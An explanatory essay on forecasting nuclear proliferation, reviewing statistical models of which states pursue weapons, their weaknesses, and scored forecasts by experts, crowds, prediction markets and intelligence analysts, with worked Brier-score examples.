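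Even if everyone agreed on the dates, two events would be too few to estimate a rate well. A standard 95% confidence interval based on two acquisitions in 35 years puts the chance of another acquisition within ten years at about 7% to 87%. The pause since North Korea's test in 2006 is some evidence that the pace has slowed. A gap of 20 years or more would have a probability of only about 8% at the long-run rate of ten acquisitions in 81 years, but about 32% at the rate since 1991, which would make the pause unremarkable.

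Wikiversity's *Forecasting nuclear proliferation*, an openly editable essay, models the time between one country's first nuclear test and the next country's, and projects the pattern 74 years ahead with error bounds. It doesn't predict which country will be next. The gaps between openly declared first tests have mostly grown. Five countries tested between 1945 and 1964, and only three have joined them in the 62 years since. A forecaster who assumes a constant rate therefore has to decide how much of the early Cold War record still applies, because the formula doesn't determine this.

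### Comparing countries year by year

To estimate which countries are most likely to seek nuclear weapons, most researchers use country-year data, a table in which each row describes one country in one year. A row for Pakistan in 1971 might record its income, its alliances, its disputes with India and whether it started a weapons programme the following year. The political scientist Nicholas Miller uses a table with 6,198 rows covering 1954 to 2000. Judging by his percentages, only 15 rows were followed by a new programme. A model that always predicted no new programme would therefore be right for 99.8% of the rows but miss all 15 programmes.

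Sonali Singh and Christopher Way assembled one of the most widely used datasets for *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004). They put each country in one of four categories: no interest, exploration, pursuit or acquisition. A government that seriously considered nuclear weapons but took no major steps counts as exploring. Pursuit requires more, such as a decision by cabinet-level officials or work on technology with no civilian use.

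"The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation" (Singh and Way, 2004) uses predictors that cover both means and motives. For means, it uses income per person and a yes-or-no measure of industrial capacity based on steel and electricity. It also includes the square of income, so that the estimated risk can rise as a poor country develops and then fall as it becomes rich. For motives, it uses long-running rivalries, recent military disputes, alliances with nuclear powers, democracy and openness to trade. The paper found that states were more likely to seek the bomb if they were economically developed, faced military threats, lacked a great power's protection and traded little with other countries.

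In a 2007 article, Jo and Gartzke studied starting a weapons programme separately from possessing weapons, since in practice states have needed a programme to get weapons. They found that security threats and technical capability helped to explain which states started programmes, while threats, economic strength and domestic politics helped to explain which states got the bomb. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme. The finding about technical capability deserves less trust than the others because the measure behind it rated North Korea below Trinidad and Tobago.

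### How large the effects are

Many of these studies use logistic regression, which relates a country's traits to the odds of an event:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of pursuit, and each *x* is a trait such as having a nuclear-armed ally. Fitting the model to the historical record gives *a* and each *b*. A one-unit increase in a trait multiplies the odds of pursuit by exp(*b*). If exp(*b*) is 2, odds of 1 to 20 become 2 to 20, and the probability rises from about 5% to 9%.

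Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, use this method to ask whether a leader's past affects the decision to seek a bomb. Their table has a row for each leader in each year and covers 1,322 leaders from 1945 to 2000. They expected former rebels to prize national independence, distrust allies' promises and accept more risk. Mao Zedong and Charles de Gaulle both fit this description. Converting the coefficients in their fullest model into odds gives these effects:

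| Trait | Effect on the odds of pursuit |
|---|---|
| Leader once took part in a rebellion | Multiplied by 8.1 |
| Defence pact with a nuclear superpower | Multiplied by 0.22 |
| Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Multiplied by 0.40 |
| Each additional neighbouring country | Multiplied by 1.25 |
| Each additional agreement to receive civilian nuclear help | Multiplied by 1.24 |
| Ten points more democratic on a 21-point scale | Multiplied by 0.43 |

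Fuhrmann and Horowitz used a state's number of neighbours as a proxy for military danger. They chose this over a count of disputes because former rebels start more disputes, so the count would absorb part of the effect they wanted to measure. When they replaced neighbours with rivalries and disputes, disputes clearly raised the odds, but rivalry had no effect distinguishable from zero. Income per person had no clear effect in either version of the model. Singh and Way, by contrast, had found that both rivalry and development mattered.

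Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that an otherwise typical country has a nearly 25% yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons under a former rebel and about a 4% chance under another leader. Both figures are high because they describe leaders who have not yet spent a year in office without a bomb programme. After one such year, the model's coefficients imply yearly chances of about 4% for a former rebel and 0.5% for any other leader, so the 25% figure does not apply to every country led by a former rebel.

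"Pursuit" in these figures includes continuing an existing programme. The dataset has Muammar Qaddafi pursuing a bomb from 1970 to 2000, so one leader's decision takes up 31 rows. Fuhrmann and Horowitz anticipated this objection and also ran a version with one row per leader. In that version, having been a rebel multiplied the odds of pursuit by about four instead of eight. The effect was still statistically significant, but the drop suggests that long programmes account for a good part of the original estimate.

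Their model fits the past very well. It gives a randomly chosen row of data in which a leader pursued the bomb a higher probability than one in which a leader didn't 97% of the time. This is probably partly because it recognises programmes that are already running, since one of its inputs counts the years a leader has gone without a programme. That would not help an analyst much in foreseeing a new one. The model also gave West Germany in 1974 a 28% chance of pursuing a bomb under Helmut Schmidt, who had never been a rebel, and 76% under an imaginary former rebel. West Germany did not start a programme. Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto, who started Pakistan's programme, does not count as a former rebel in their data.

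### Do nuclear power stations lead to bombs?

Victor Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator, called civilian nuclear energy the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". Miller doubts that nuclear energy leads many states to the bomb. A power programme trains engineers and can produce plutonium, but it also attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and makes a country depend on imported fuel and equipment that suppliers can cut off. He counts 28 countries that had a power reactor running or under construction by 2009 and never pursued a weapon.

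His simplest comparisons depend on what counts as a nuclear energy programme:

| Countries compared | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| With a working power reactor | 0.17% |
| Without one | 0.25% |
| With a power reactor working or under construction | 0.51% |
| With neither | 0.20% |

The 0.17% figure for countries with working reactors comes from a single country, Argentina. Pakistan's first power reactor began operating in December 1972, eleven months after its weapons programme began. If the reactor had opened two years earlier, the figure would have been 0.34%, higher rather than lower than the figure for countries without a working reactor.

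Miller then controlled for differences in wealth, industry, politics and military danger. He tested three measures of a nuclear energy programme, each in three models. Programmes were associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons in seven of the nine models, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of them. He acknowledges that with so few cases the tests have limited power to detect a real effect. His results are good evidence against the claim that most nuclear energy programmes lead to weapons, but they can't rule out a moderate increase in risk.

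Studies of nuclear assistance seem to contradict Miller's study of reactors. Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue weapons, and Jeffrey Kaplow and Robert Brown found the same for countries that received IAEA technical help with the fuel cycle. But more than 20 countries signed agreements related to nuclear power and never started building a power station, so the studies of agreements and Miller's study compare different groups of countries. Help with enrichment or reprocessing may bring a state closer to a bomb while an ordinary power station does not. Governments already interested in weapons may also ask for more help.

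Models can also use a state's pursuit of other weapons as a predictor. Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang found in 2014 that states tended to pursue nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together, but lost interest in the other two once they had nuclear weapons. If so, a chemical weapons programme in a state without nuclear weapons is a sign that its government may want them too. Gartzke and Kroenig, who edited the journal issue in which the article appeared, reported that most of the contributors used the same earlier lists of which states sought the bomb, or improved versions of them. Studies that share a list can share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

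### Five weaknesses

*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) identified five problems with earlier statistical studies. Later models have only partly solved some of these problems.

- **Dates are uncertain, and researchers seldom test alternatives.** Miller uses Way's updated list of states that pursued the bomb, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz use an earlier version of Bleek's. Of the 18 countries that at least one list has pursuing weapons since 1954, the two agree on only 12. Way includes Argentina, Australia, Egypt, Syria and Taiwan, while Bleek includes Yugoslavia. To their credit, Fuhrmann and Horowitz repeated their analysis with other lists, and the effect of a rebel past became stronger.
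- **The models omit important causes and measure others badly.** Prestige and the influence of nuclear bureaucracies are hard to put into a table, so studies often leave them out.
- **Researchers choose data and methods because they are convenient.** Montgomery and Sagan use the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan to show the danger of ready-made datasets. Many such datasets count a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, and the official tolls for Kargil add up to about that number. A small revision can therefore decide whether a dataset shows two nuclear-armed states at war.
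- **Some findings are already well known.** It is hardly news that countries with more nuclear expertise are more likely to build a bomb. Miller calls a test of that claim close to tautological.
- **Studies can pass over facts that matter for policy.** An average across 150 countries may hide the one unusual case that a government most needs to understand.

Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor measure of the treaty's effect. Members are less likely to pursue a bomb, but CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that governments choose whether to join. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up nothing by signing, so members might have pursued fewer bombs even if the treaty had no effect. Measuring the effect properly would require something close to random membership, and no such experiment is possible.

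Membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can help forecasters if members are less likely to seek a bomb, even if the treaty doesn't cause their restraint. But nearly every country has now joined, including Iran, so membership is now little help in identifying the countries likely to seek one. It was more informative in 1975, when a government's refusal to join might have been a clue to its nuclear plans.

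### Explaining old cases and predicting new ones

Most of these studies test a model on the same cases the researchers used to build it. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Mark Bell (2016) examined whether the models could also predict cases they were not built on. He used three methods to test 31 variables that earlier studies had found significant.

Extreme bounds analysis tests whether a finding depends on the other variables in the model. A researcher estimates the effect of a variable such as rivalry many times, each time with a different set of controls. If the estimate changes sign or is often close to zero, the original result may have depended on the particular controls chosen. With 31 variables, each one can be tested with 4,060 different sets of three controls.

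Cross-validation tests how well a model predicts cases that were not used to fit it. The researcher divides the data into, for example, five parts, fits the model on four of them and predicts the fifth. The researcher repeats this until each part has been predicted once, then averages the errors. To see whether a variable helps, the researcher compares the average error with and without it. The researcher must divide the data carefully, because if Libya in 1975 is in one part and Libya in 1976 is in another, the data used to fit the model effectively include the answer to the test. A table like Miller's also has only 15 new programmes, so each of the five parts would contain only about three.

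A random forest can detect combinations of traits that a standard regression would miss. It consists of hundreds of decision trees, each built from a random sample of the data. A tree might first separate states with a dangerous rival from those without one, then divide the threatened states by whether they have a nuclear-armed ally. The forest's prediction is the average of the trees' predictions. A researcher can measure how much a variable matters by shuffling its values and checking how much worse the predictions become.

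Bell found that most of the 31 variables did not strongly explain even past cases, and that fewer still improved predictions. He concluded that the statistical findings about proliferation are more tentative than scholars usually realise.

A variable can fit past cases by chance and then fail to predict new ones. Suppose a researcher tests 31 traits that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, using the usual 5% standard of significance. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one trait looks significant is 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80%. Journals are more likely to publish a significant result than a null one, even when the trait is of no use for predicting new cases.

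A trait with a real effect can also be a poor predictor if it is common. About 36% of the observations in Fuhrmann and Horowitz's data have a former rebel in power. In the 1980s, former rebels were pursuing a bomb in 8.4% of their years in office, compared with 2.2% for other leaders. An analyst who flagged every former rebel would therefore have been wrong for more than 90% of those years.

Bell's results show that the published models provide little support for a confident forecast about a particular country. Alliances and rivalries may still matter, because a real cause can easily look weak or inconsistent when there are only a few cases.

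### A reply from the case-study side

Solingen and Malnight (2023) accept most of Bell's criticism in their reply, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, but say that specialists already knew about the weaknesses. They blame much of the models' poor performance on bad measurement. The effect of a military threat, for example, depends on how a government's leaders interpret it, so a count of disputes is a crude measure of what they fear.

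Solingen and Malnight make a similar complaint about trade. Solingen's theory links nuclear restraint to rulers' dependence on the world economy, and statisticians usually test it using the ratio of trade to national income. But a ruler can tie his political future to exports while they are still small. They point out that South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, turned to the world economy in 1964, when the country still traded very little. They add that none of Bell's 31 variables measures the strength of the political groups that favour openness.

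The Korean example shows a flaw in the trade measure, but it is also a problem for the theory. Fuhrmann and Horowitz date Park's pursuit of a bomb to 1970–1975, well after he turned to exports, so the theory fits South Korea's later retreat better than its decision to start. Solingen and Malnight also base their case mainly on the pattern since the 1970s, in which governments that gave up the bomb were often opening their economies at about the same time.

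They would prefer careful comparisons of individual countries, combined with statistics where suitable data exist. Case studies can trace how a government reached a decision and reveal causes that datasets omit. But a scholar who already knows that a state gave up its bomb may find it easier to conclude that supporters of trade were powerful there. Case studies therefore need an out-of-sample test as much as regressions do. Researchers could rate the strength of each government's trade-minded supporters before learning what it did about nuclear weapons, then compare the ratings with what happened.

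### Building a model to forecast

Some researchers have tried to predict proliferation instead of explaining it. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built the Department of Energy a model that combines technical evidence with political factors. *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity for Nuclear Proliferation* (Coles, Dalton and colleagues, 2011) describes the model as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that a user can update as evidence arrives.

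Their first version had two main parts, capability and motivation. Capability depended on a country's technical knowledge, materials and economy. Motivation depended on the stability of its region, its ties to other states and whether its neighbours were developing nuclear weapons. They later added the effect of treaties, inspections and sanctions.

A much smaller network with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose that the yearly chance of pursuit depends only on these two traits:

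| | High capability | Low capability |
|---|---|---|
| High motivation | 20% | 4% |
| Low motivation | 1% | 0% |

An analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a government is highly motivated and, independently, a 60% chance that its capability is high. Weighting each cell by its probability gives (0.18 × 20%) + (0.12 × 4%) + (0.42 × 1%), or 4.5%. After a new leader praises nuclear weapons, the analyst raises the probability of high motivation to 90%. The same calculation now gives 12.3%, although the capability estimate is unchanged. The analyst can see which number caused the change, and a colleague who disagrees with it can replace it.

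The laboratory's specialists used their own judgement to set the probabilities in the real network. The team then tested it with a method they call back-casting, using data on more than 150 countries from 1939 to 2000. They gave the model a country's data for a past year, used it to estimate the country's status in that same year, and compared the estimate with Singh and Way's four categories. The model performed better with technical and social factors together than with either kind alone. This result is consistent with Pakistan's history, in which a change of leader mattered more than any change in industry.

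Back-casting is an easier test than forecasting. The specialists who set the probabilities already knew which countries had built the bomb, and this could have influenced their estimates even if they tried to ignore it. Coles and colleagues also drew on theories that scholars had developed from the same history. After testing the model, they adjusted it and suggested further changes to bring its results closer to the known outcomes. Such tuning almost always improves the fit to the past, but it may make predictions worse if it tailors the model to the peculiarities of old cases. The team acknowledges that the final models were not perfectly calibrated, and that each result describes a single moment and leaves out how one state's programme provokes others to respond.

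Kaplow and Erik Gartzke (2016) took up the harder task of predicting cases outside the sample. Their report for the Naval Postgraduate School, *High Reliability Forecasting Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, used statistical learning methods to compare how well rival theories predict. They looked for triggers, their term for the conditions under which a country that could build a bomb is most likely to start trying. Knowing these conditions is more useful to governments than knowing why any country might want a bomb, because so many states now have some degree of latency.

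The project's 2015 outline proposed a model that would produce more than a yes-or-no result, and listed uses ranging from collecting intelligence to "credible military action". Whether a model is good enough for either use depends on how many of its alarms are false.

The low base rate makes false alarms even more common in yearly forecasts than in forecasts for a whole decade. Miller's data contain 15 new programmes in 6,198 country-years. A model that caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 5% of the other country-years would produce about 13 or 14 correct alarms and 309 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the other country-years, about 18% would be right. An alarm with an 18% chance of being right could easily justify a closer look at a country, but not bombing it.

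### When the causes change

All these tests assume that the future will resemble the past. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow checks that assumption. He fits models to a limited span of years, tests them on data from other periods, then moves the span along and repeats this. If the causes of proliferation were the same throughout the nuclear age, a model built on one period should predict other periods about equally well, but he finds that the causes have changed.

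There are several plausible reasons. Nuclear technology is easier to get than it was in 1945, the Cold War alliances have changed or disappeared, and the treaty and its inspections did not exist when the first states built nuclear weapons. Industrial capacity may have been a good predictor when every state had to invent most of the process itself, but it would have predicted North Korea's program poorly.

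Kaplow's finding also affects how to interpret other tests. Ordinary cross-validation may fit a model partly on data from the 1980s and then test its predictions for the 1960s. A model could pass that test but fail one that uses only earlier years to predict later ones. Forecasters never have data from later years, so they should prefer the second kind of test.

Older cases add evidence, but partly about conditions that no longer exist. Using only recent data would avoid this problem but could leave almost no programmes to study. At the average pace in Miller's table, about six new programmes start every 20 years. Way's list has no country starting to pursue a bomb between 2001 and 2009, when it ends.

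In other work, using data from 1968 to 2010, Kaplow found that members of the non-proliferation regime were more likely to pursue weapons when other states had recently violated its rules. If violations encourage other states to seek weapons, a model that treats each country separately will underestimate the chance that several start programs at once. It will also miss some of the danger in Iran's dispute with the inspectors, because other governments are watching what happens to a state that breaks the rules.

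## Expert and crowd forecasts that were scored

Human forecasters can weigh things that statistical models leave out, such as a new leader's speeches. To find out whether this makes them more accurate, someone has to record their probabilities and later compare them with what happened. Few people have done this for nuclear weapons, because it can take decades.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

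Suppose that in 1997 two analysts estimated North Korea's and Libya's chances of testing a nuclear weapon within 25 years. North Korea tested one in 2006, and Libya did not.

| | North Korea | Libya | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 80%: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 30%: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | 0.065 |
| Analyst B | 40%: (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 | 10%: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | 0.185 |

Analyst B was closer on Libya but did worse overall, because squaring makes one large error cost more than several small ones.

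The score rewards two skills. Calibration means that events a forecaster rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Resolution is the ability to tell apart the cases that will happen from those that won't. Statisticians can split the score accordingly:

Brier score = calibration error + *b*(1 − *b*) − resolution

Here *b* is the base rate, and *b*(1 − *b*) measures how uncertain the events were, regardless of who forecast them. To find the other two terms, a researcher groups the forecasts by stated probability and calculates how often the events in each group happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that frequency and the stated probability. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and the base rate.

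As an example, suppose that two of 20 countries acquire a bomb, so the base rate is 10%:

| Forecast | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every country | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 40% for five countries, including the two that acquire it; 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 80% for the same five; 0% for the rest | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

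Picking out the right five countries is useful, but a forecaster who gives them 80% instead of 40% loses that advantage and scores 0.10, the same as answering 0% for every country. A low Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple rule.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Tetlock and colleagues collected one of the few sets of nuclear forecasts old enough to score over 25 years. They questioned 13 people in 1988, four of them experts, and 34 in 1997, 11 of them experts. The 1988 experts had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation, and the 1997 experts had written about these subjects. The rest were well-educated generalists.

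Each forecaster considered 20 states and, as a single additional candidate, any terrorist group or other non-state actor. They estimated the chance that each candidate would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. India and Israel were on the 1988 list, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan took their places in 1997.

Three countries met the conditions by 2022: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so five of the 42 questions had positive outcomes at 25 years.

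| Years ahead | Share that happened | Experts' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score | Always answering 0% | Giving every candidate the actual base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| All | 8% | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

On five-year forecasts, the experts did no better than someone who always answered 0%. On 10- and 25-year forecasts, they did much better, even compared with a rule that used the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

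Both groups were well calibrated. The experts' advantage came from resolution, where they scored 0.046 against the generalists' 0.023. At 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to the other candidates. Generalists gave 52% and 13%.

Tetlock and colleagues also counted every forecast above 50% as an alarm. Of the experts' 66 alarms, 15 (23%) were false, compared with 37 of the generalists' 83 (45%). The counts suggest that the experts' alarms were more reliable mainly because the experts recognised more of the real cases, not because they were more restrained. Leaving aside forecasts of exactly 50%, both groups raised an alarm in only about 2% of the cases where nothing happened, but when a country did become a declared nuclear power, experts raised one 74% of the time and generalists 41%.

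One forecaster, for example, thought in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them. The forecaster believed that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, that North Korea was five to ten years away (it tested a bomb nine years later), and that sanctions would not overcome nationalism in either region. The forecaster found the Middle East harder to predict, because several states had the means but Israel and the United States were watching them.

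Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a few questions might reproduce most of the experts' forecasts: whether the state has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, strikes or aid could persuade it to stop. A state would be a serious risk if the first two answers were yes and the last two were no. They have not tested these questions as a forecasting method.

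### Why experts had no advantage on borders

In 1997 the same 34 people answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Nine of them had written about such conflicts. Nine of the 40 changes happened within 25 years, including the secession of part of Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory. The specialists' average Brier score was 0.097 and the others' was 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On average, both groups underestimated the likelihood of border changes, whereas they had somewhat overestimated nuclear proliferation.

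Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the steps needed to build a bomb follow from well-understood engineering, while nobody has equally good principles for predicting when a state will break up. That is plausible, but the experts may also have had an easier task with nuclear weapons. Five of the candidates (Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya) had known weapons programmes by 1997. The experts mostly had to judge which of these would lead to a test. None of the candidates started a programme from nothing and reached a bomb by 2022, so the study can't show whether experts would have predicted such a case.

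### Weaknesses of the study

The results depend on 15 sets of expert answers and three countries. The main significance test compares experts' and generalists' scores on 126 items, but Pakistan accounts for six of them because it appears at three horizons in two surveys. If experts understood Pakistan better, that knowledge would count six times. The evidence for an expert advantage is therefore weaker than the test makes it look.

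The question also measured something narrower than acquisition. India and Pakistan had a weapons capability well before 1998, so for these countries the forecasters were predicting an open declaration and tests. South Africa had secret bombs in 1988 but counted as a "no", because it never declared them while it had them. An expert who suspected the arsenal and gave South Africa a high probability would have lost points.

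Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock and colleagues told them to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers, including those about borders, were zero. The scale could not distinguish a 4% risk from a negligible one, although many governments would treat them very differently. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country.

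The researchers chose the candidates, and an easier list would have improved everybody's scores. Critics could say that any reader of a good newspaper could have dismissed Sweden or Nigeria. Tetlock and colleagues reply that experts still did better on the three countries that tested weapons, and on a wider set that added Iran and then other states under suspicion. The test on three countries proves little, because when every outcome is positive, whoever gives higher probabilities scores better. The wider set is a fairer test because false alarms also lower a forecaster's score.

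They also rescored the forecasts under different histories. If Iran had become a nuclear state before 2022, the experts' advantage would have grown slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, it would have shrunk to 0.36. The advantage doesn't seem to depend on whether these countries became nuclear states, though these checks use the same few forecasters.

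### How risk builds up over the years

A small yearly risk can become a large one over decades. If an event has a chance *p* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the risk is 2% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without the event is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so the cumulative risk is about 40%. Adding up the yearly risks would give 50%, which is too high, and using the yearly figure for the whole period would give 2%, which is far too low.

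Tetlock and colleagues used the formula to check whether people's forecasts for different periods were consistent. If the risk stays constant, a forecaster who gives 20% for the first five years should give 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. On average, the forecasters' later answers were about 8 percentage points from what the formula implied and 10 points from what simple addition would give. Most forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their estimates too slowly for the longer periods. The proliferation experts' answers were closest to the formula.

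Raising an estimate only slowly as the forecast period gets longer isn't always a mistake, because the forecaster may be unsure what the yearly risk is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a government has a 4% yearly chance of building a bomb and that it has no chance at all. Her estimate should be 2% for the first year and about 32% for 25 years. A constant 2% yearly risk would give about 40% over 25 years, but her estimate should be lower because each year without a bomb makes it more likely that the government was never going to build one.

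Rounding also distorts the comparison. A forecaster who believed the five-year risk was 4% had to write down zero. If the risk stayed constant, it would reach about 18% over 25 years, which she would write as 20%. Her beliefs would be consistent, but the formula would show a jump from zero to 20%.

### Why averages do well

Averaging several people's forecasts usually improves them. Suppose three analysts give a country a 20%, 60% and 70% chance of testing a bomb, and it does. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09, an average of about 0.30. The average of their forecasts is 50%, which scores 0.25.

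The squared error of an average forecast equals the group's average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts, so the average can never score worse than its members do on average. The gain is larger when the members disagree more. But the analyst who said 70% beat the group, and averaging would not have helped if all three had made the same mistake. In 2002, American agencies agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and averaging their views would have produced the same wrong answer.

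A simple average can also be too close to the base rate when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and two analysts each have separate evidence that is three times as likely if a country has a weapons programme. Each should raise the probability to 25%, so their average is 25%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would triple the odds of one to nine twice and get even odds, or 50%.

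Tetlock and colleagues tested the simple average against a more complicated method designed for this problem, the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator. It starts from a base rate and uses how far the forecasts depart from that rate to estimate how much separate information the forecasters have. With enough forecasters, both methods beat the typical individual and the base-rate rule, though each extra forecaster helped less than the one before. The complicated method did best at 5 and 10 years, and the simple average did slightly better at 25 years, perhaps because forecasters' disagreements at that range were mostly noise.

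The comparison favours the complicated method because the researchers gave it the actual base rates, which they knew only in 2022. A government using the method today would have to choose a base rate, and reasonable choices for nuclear weapons differ widely.

### Scoring intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies make far more forecasts than academics do, but *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most agencies don't track the accuracy of their forecasts. Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat is an exception. Analysts in its Middle East and Africa division put numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports, but not in the finished versions sent to readers.

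Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 intelligence forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. A typical forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside specialists determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of a sample of 50 forecasts that both checked.

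The Canadian analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Calibration error was 0.016, uncertainty 0.240 and resolution 0.182. Resolution divided by uncertainty gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts accounted for, which was 76%. The same calculation gives 59% for the proliferation experts of 1988 and 1997, and 30% for the generalists. The proliferation experts had a lower (better) Brier score than the Canadians, 0.034 against 0.074, but they forecast much rarer events, for which a low score is easier to get.

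The Canadian analysts erred mostly by being too cautious. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this after the fact by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%. This cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, they derived the correction from the same forecasts that it improved, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

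Training may make the problem worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that analysts learn to guard against overconfidence but are taught almost nothing about underconfidence. An analyst who follows this training may give probabilities closer to the middle of the scale, where forecasts are least useful to a minister.

Mandel and Barnes left out some forecasts, which could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. They excluded about 20% of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous, and another group because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might" without a number. Including these forecasts does not overturn the result. Scoring the ambiguous outcomes as partly or wholly uncertain raised the Brier score to 0.090, and treating the vague forecasts as 50% raised it to 0.097.

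The more serious objection is that the questions may have been easy. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, note that 96% of the forecasts extended less than a year ahead and that more than half scored almost perfectly. Specialists also labelled some questions "harder" only after the events, when it is difficult to remember how uncertain the outcomes had seemed. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that used verbal probabilities and again found good calibration and too much caution. It found no support for easy topics as the explanation, partly because the reports' most prominent judgements were as accurate as the rest. This only partly answers the objection, because prominent judgements are not necessarily hard ones.

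For nuclear proliferation, the short horizons matter more than the difficulty ratings. Correctly forecasting that a government will not start a war within six months is valuable, but it is little evidence that the same analyst could foresee a weapons programme ten years ahead.

### Tournaments and a market for spies

Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies paid five university groups to compete at forecasting world events. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes hundreds of questions like those analysts face, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. The groups could use any method, and the group with the best Brier score won.

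The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped to lead. It collected forecasts from volunteers around the world. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years, and found that people who forecast well tended to keep doing so. This is good evidence of skill, because people who were merely lucky would not have kept doing well for long. Those with the best records became known as superforecasters.

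In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the tournament into broad bands like those behind the agencies' approved phrases for probability. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so an analyst who believes an event has a 60% chance but writes only "likely" discards useful information.

It is less certain that the volunteers beat professional analysts. Tetlock and Mellers say that their best teams had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts over similar periods, though on different questions. They also cite a 2013 *Washington Post* column reporting that the tournament's best methods had beaten the US intelligence agencies. The column is second-hand evidence about classified forecasts, and Tetlock and Mellers had won the tournament themselves.

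In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) made a more direct comparison inside the agencies. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. The agencies ran one on a classified network, where several hundred regular participants traded with points instead of money.

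Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports and posted them on the market as questions. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts who had not written them read them and estimated the implied probabilities. On average, the market's probabilities were 11.4 percentage points closer to the outcomes than the analysts' estimates.

The readers' own forecasts make the crowd's apparent advantage over the reports harder to interpret. Before opening each report, readers estimated the probability of the same event themselves. These estimates had an average Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.252 for the probabilities they later attributed to the reports, and were about as accurate as the market. Readers also tended to attribute probabilities to the reports that were similar to their own estimates, with a correlation of 0.52. Some of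 the reports' apparent inaccuracy may therefore have come from turning vague prose into numbers, and some from the readers' own opinions.

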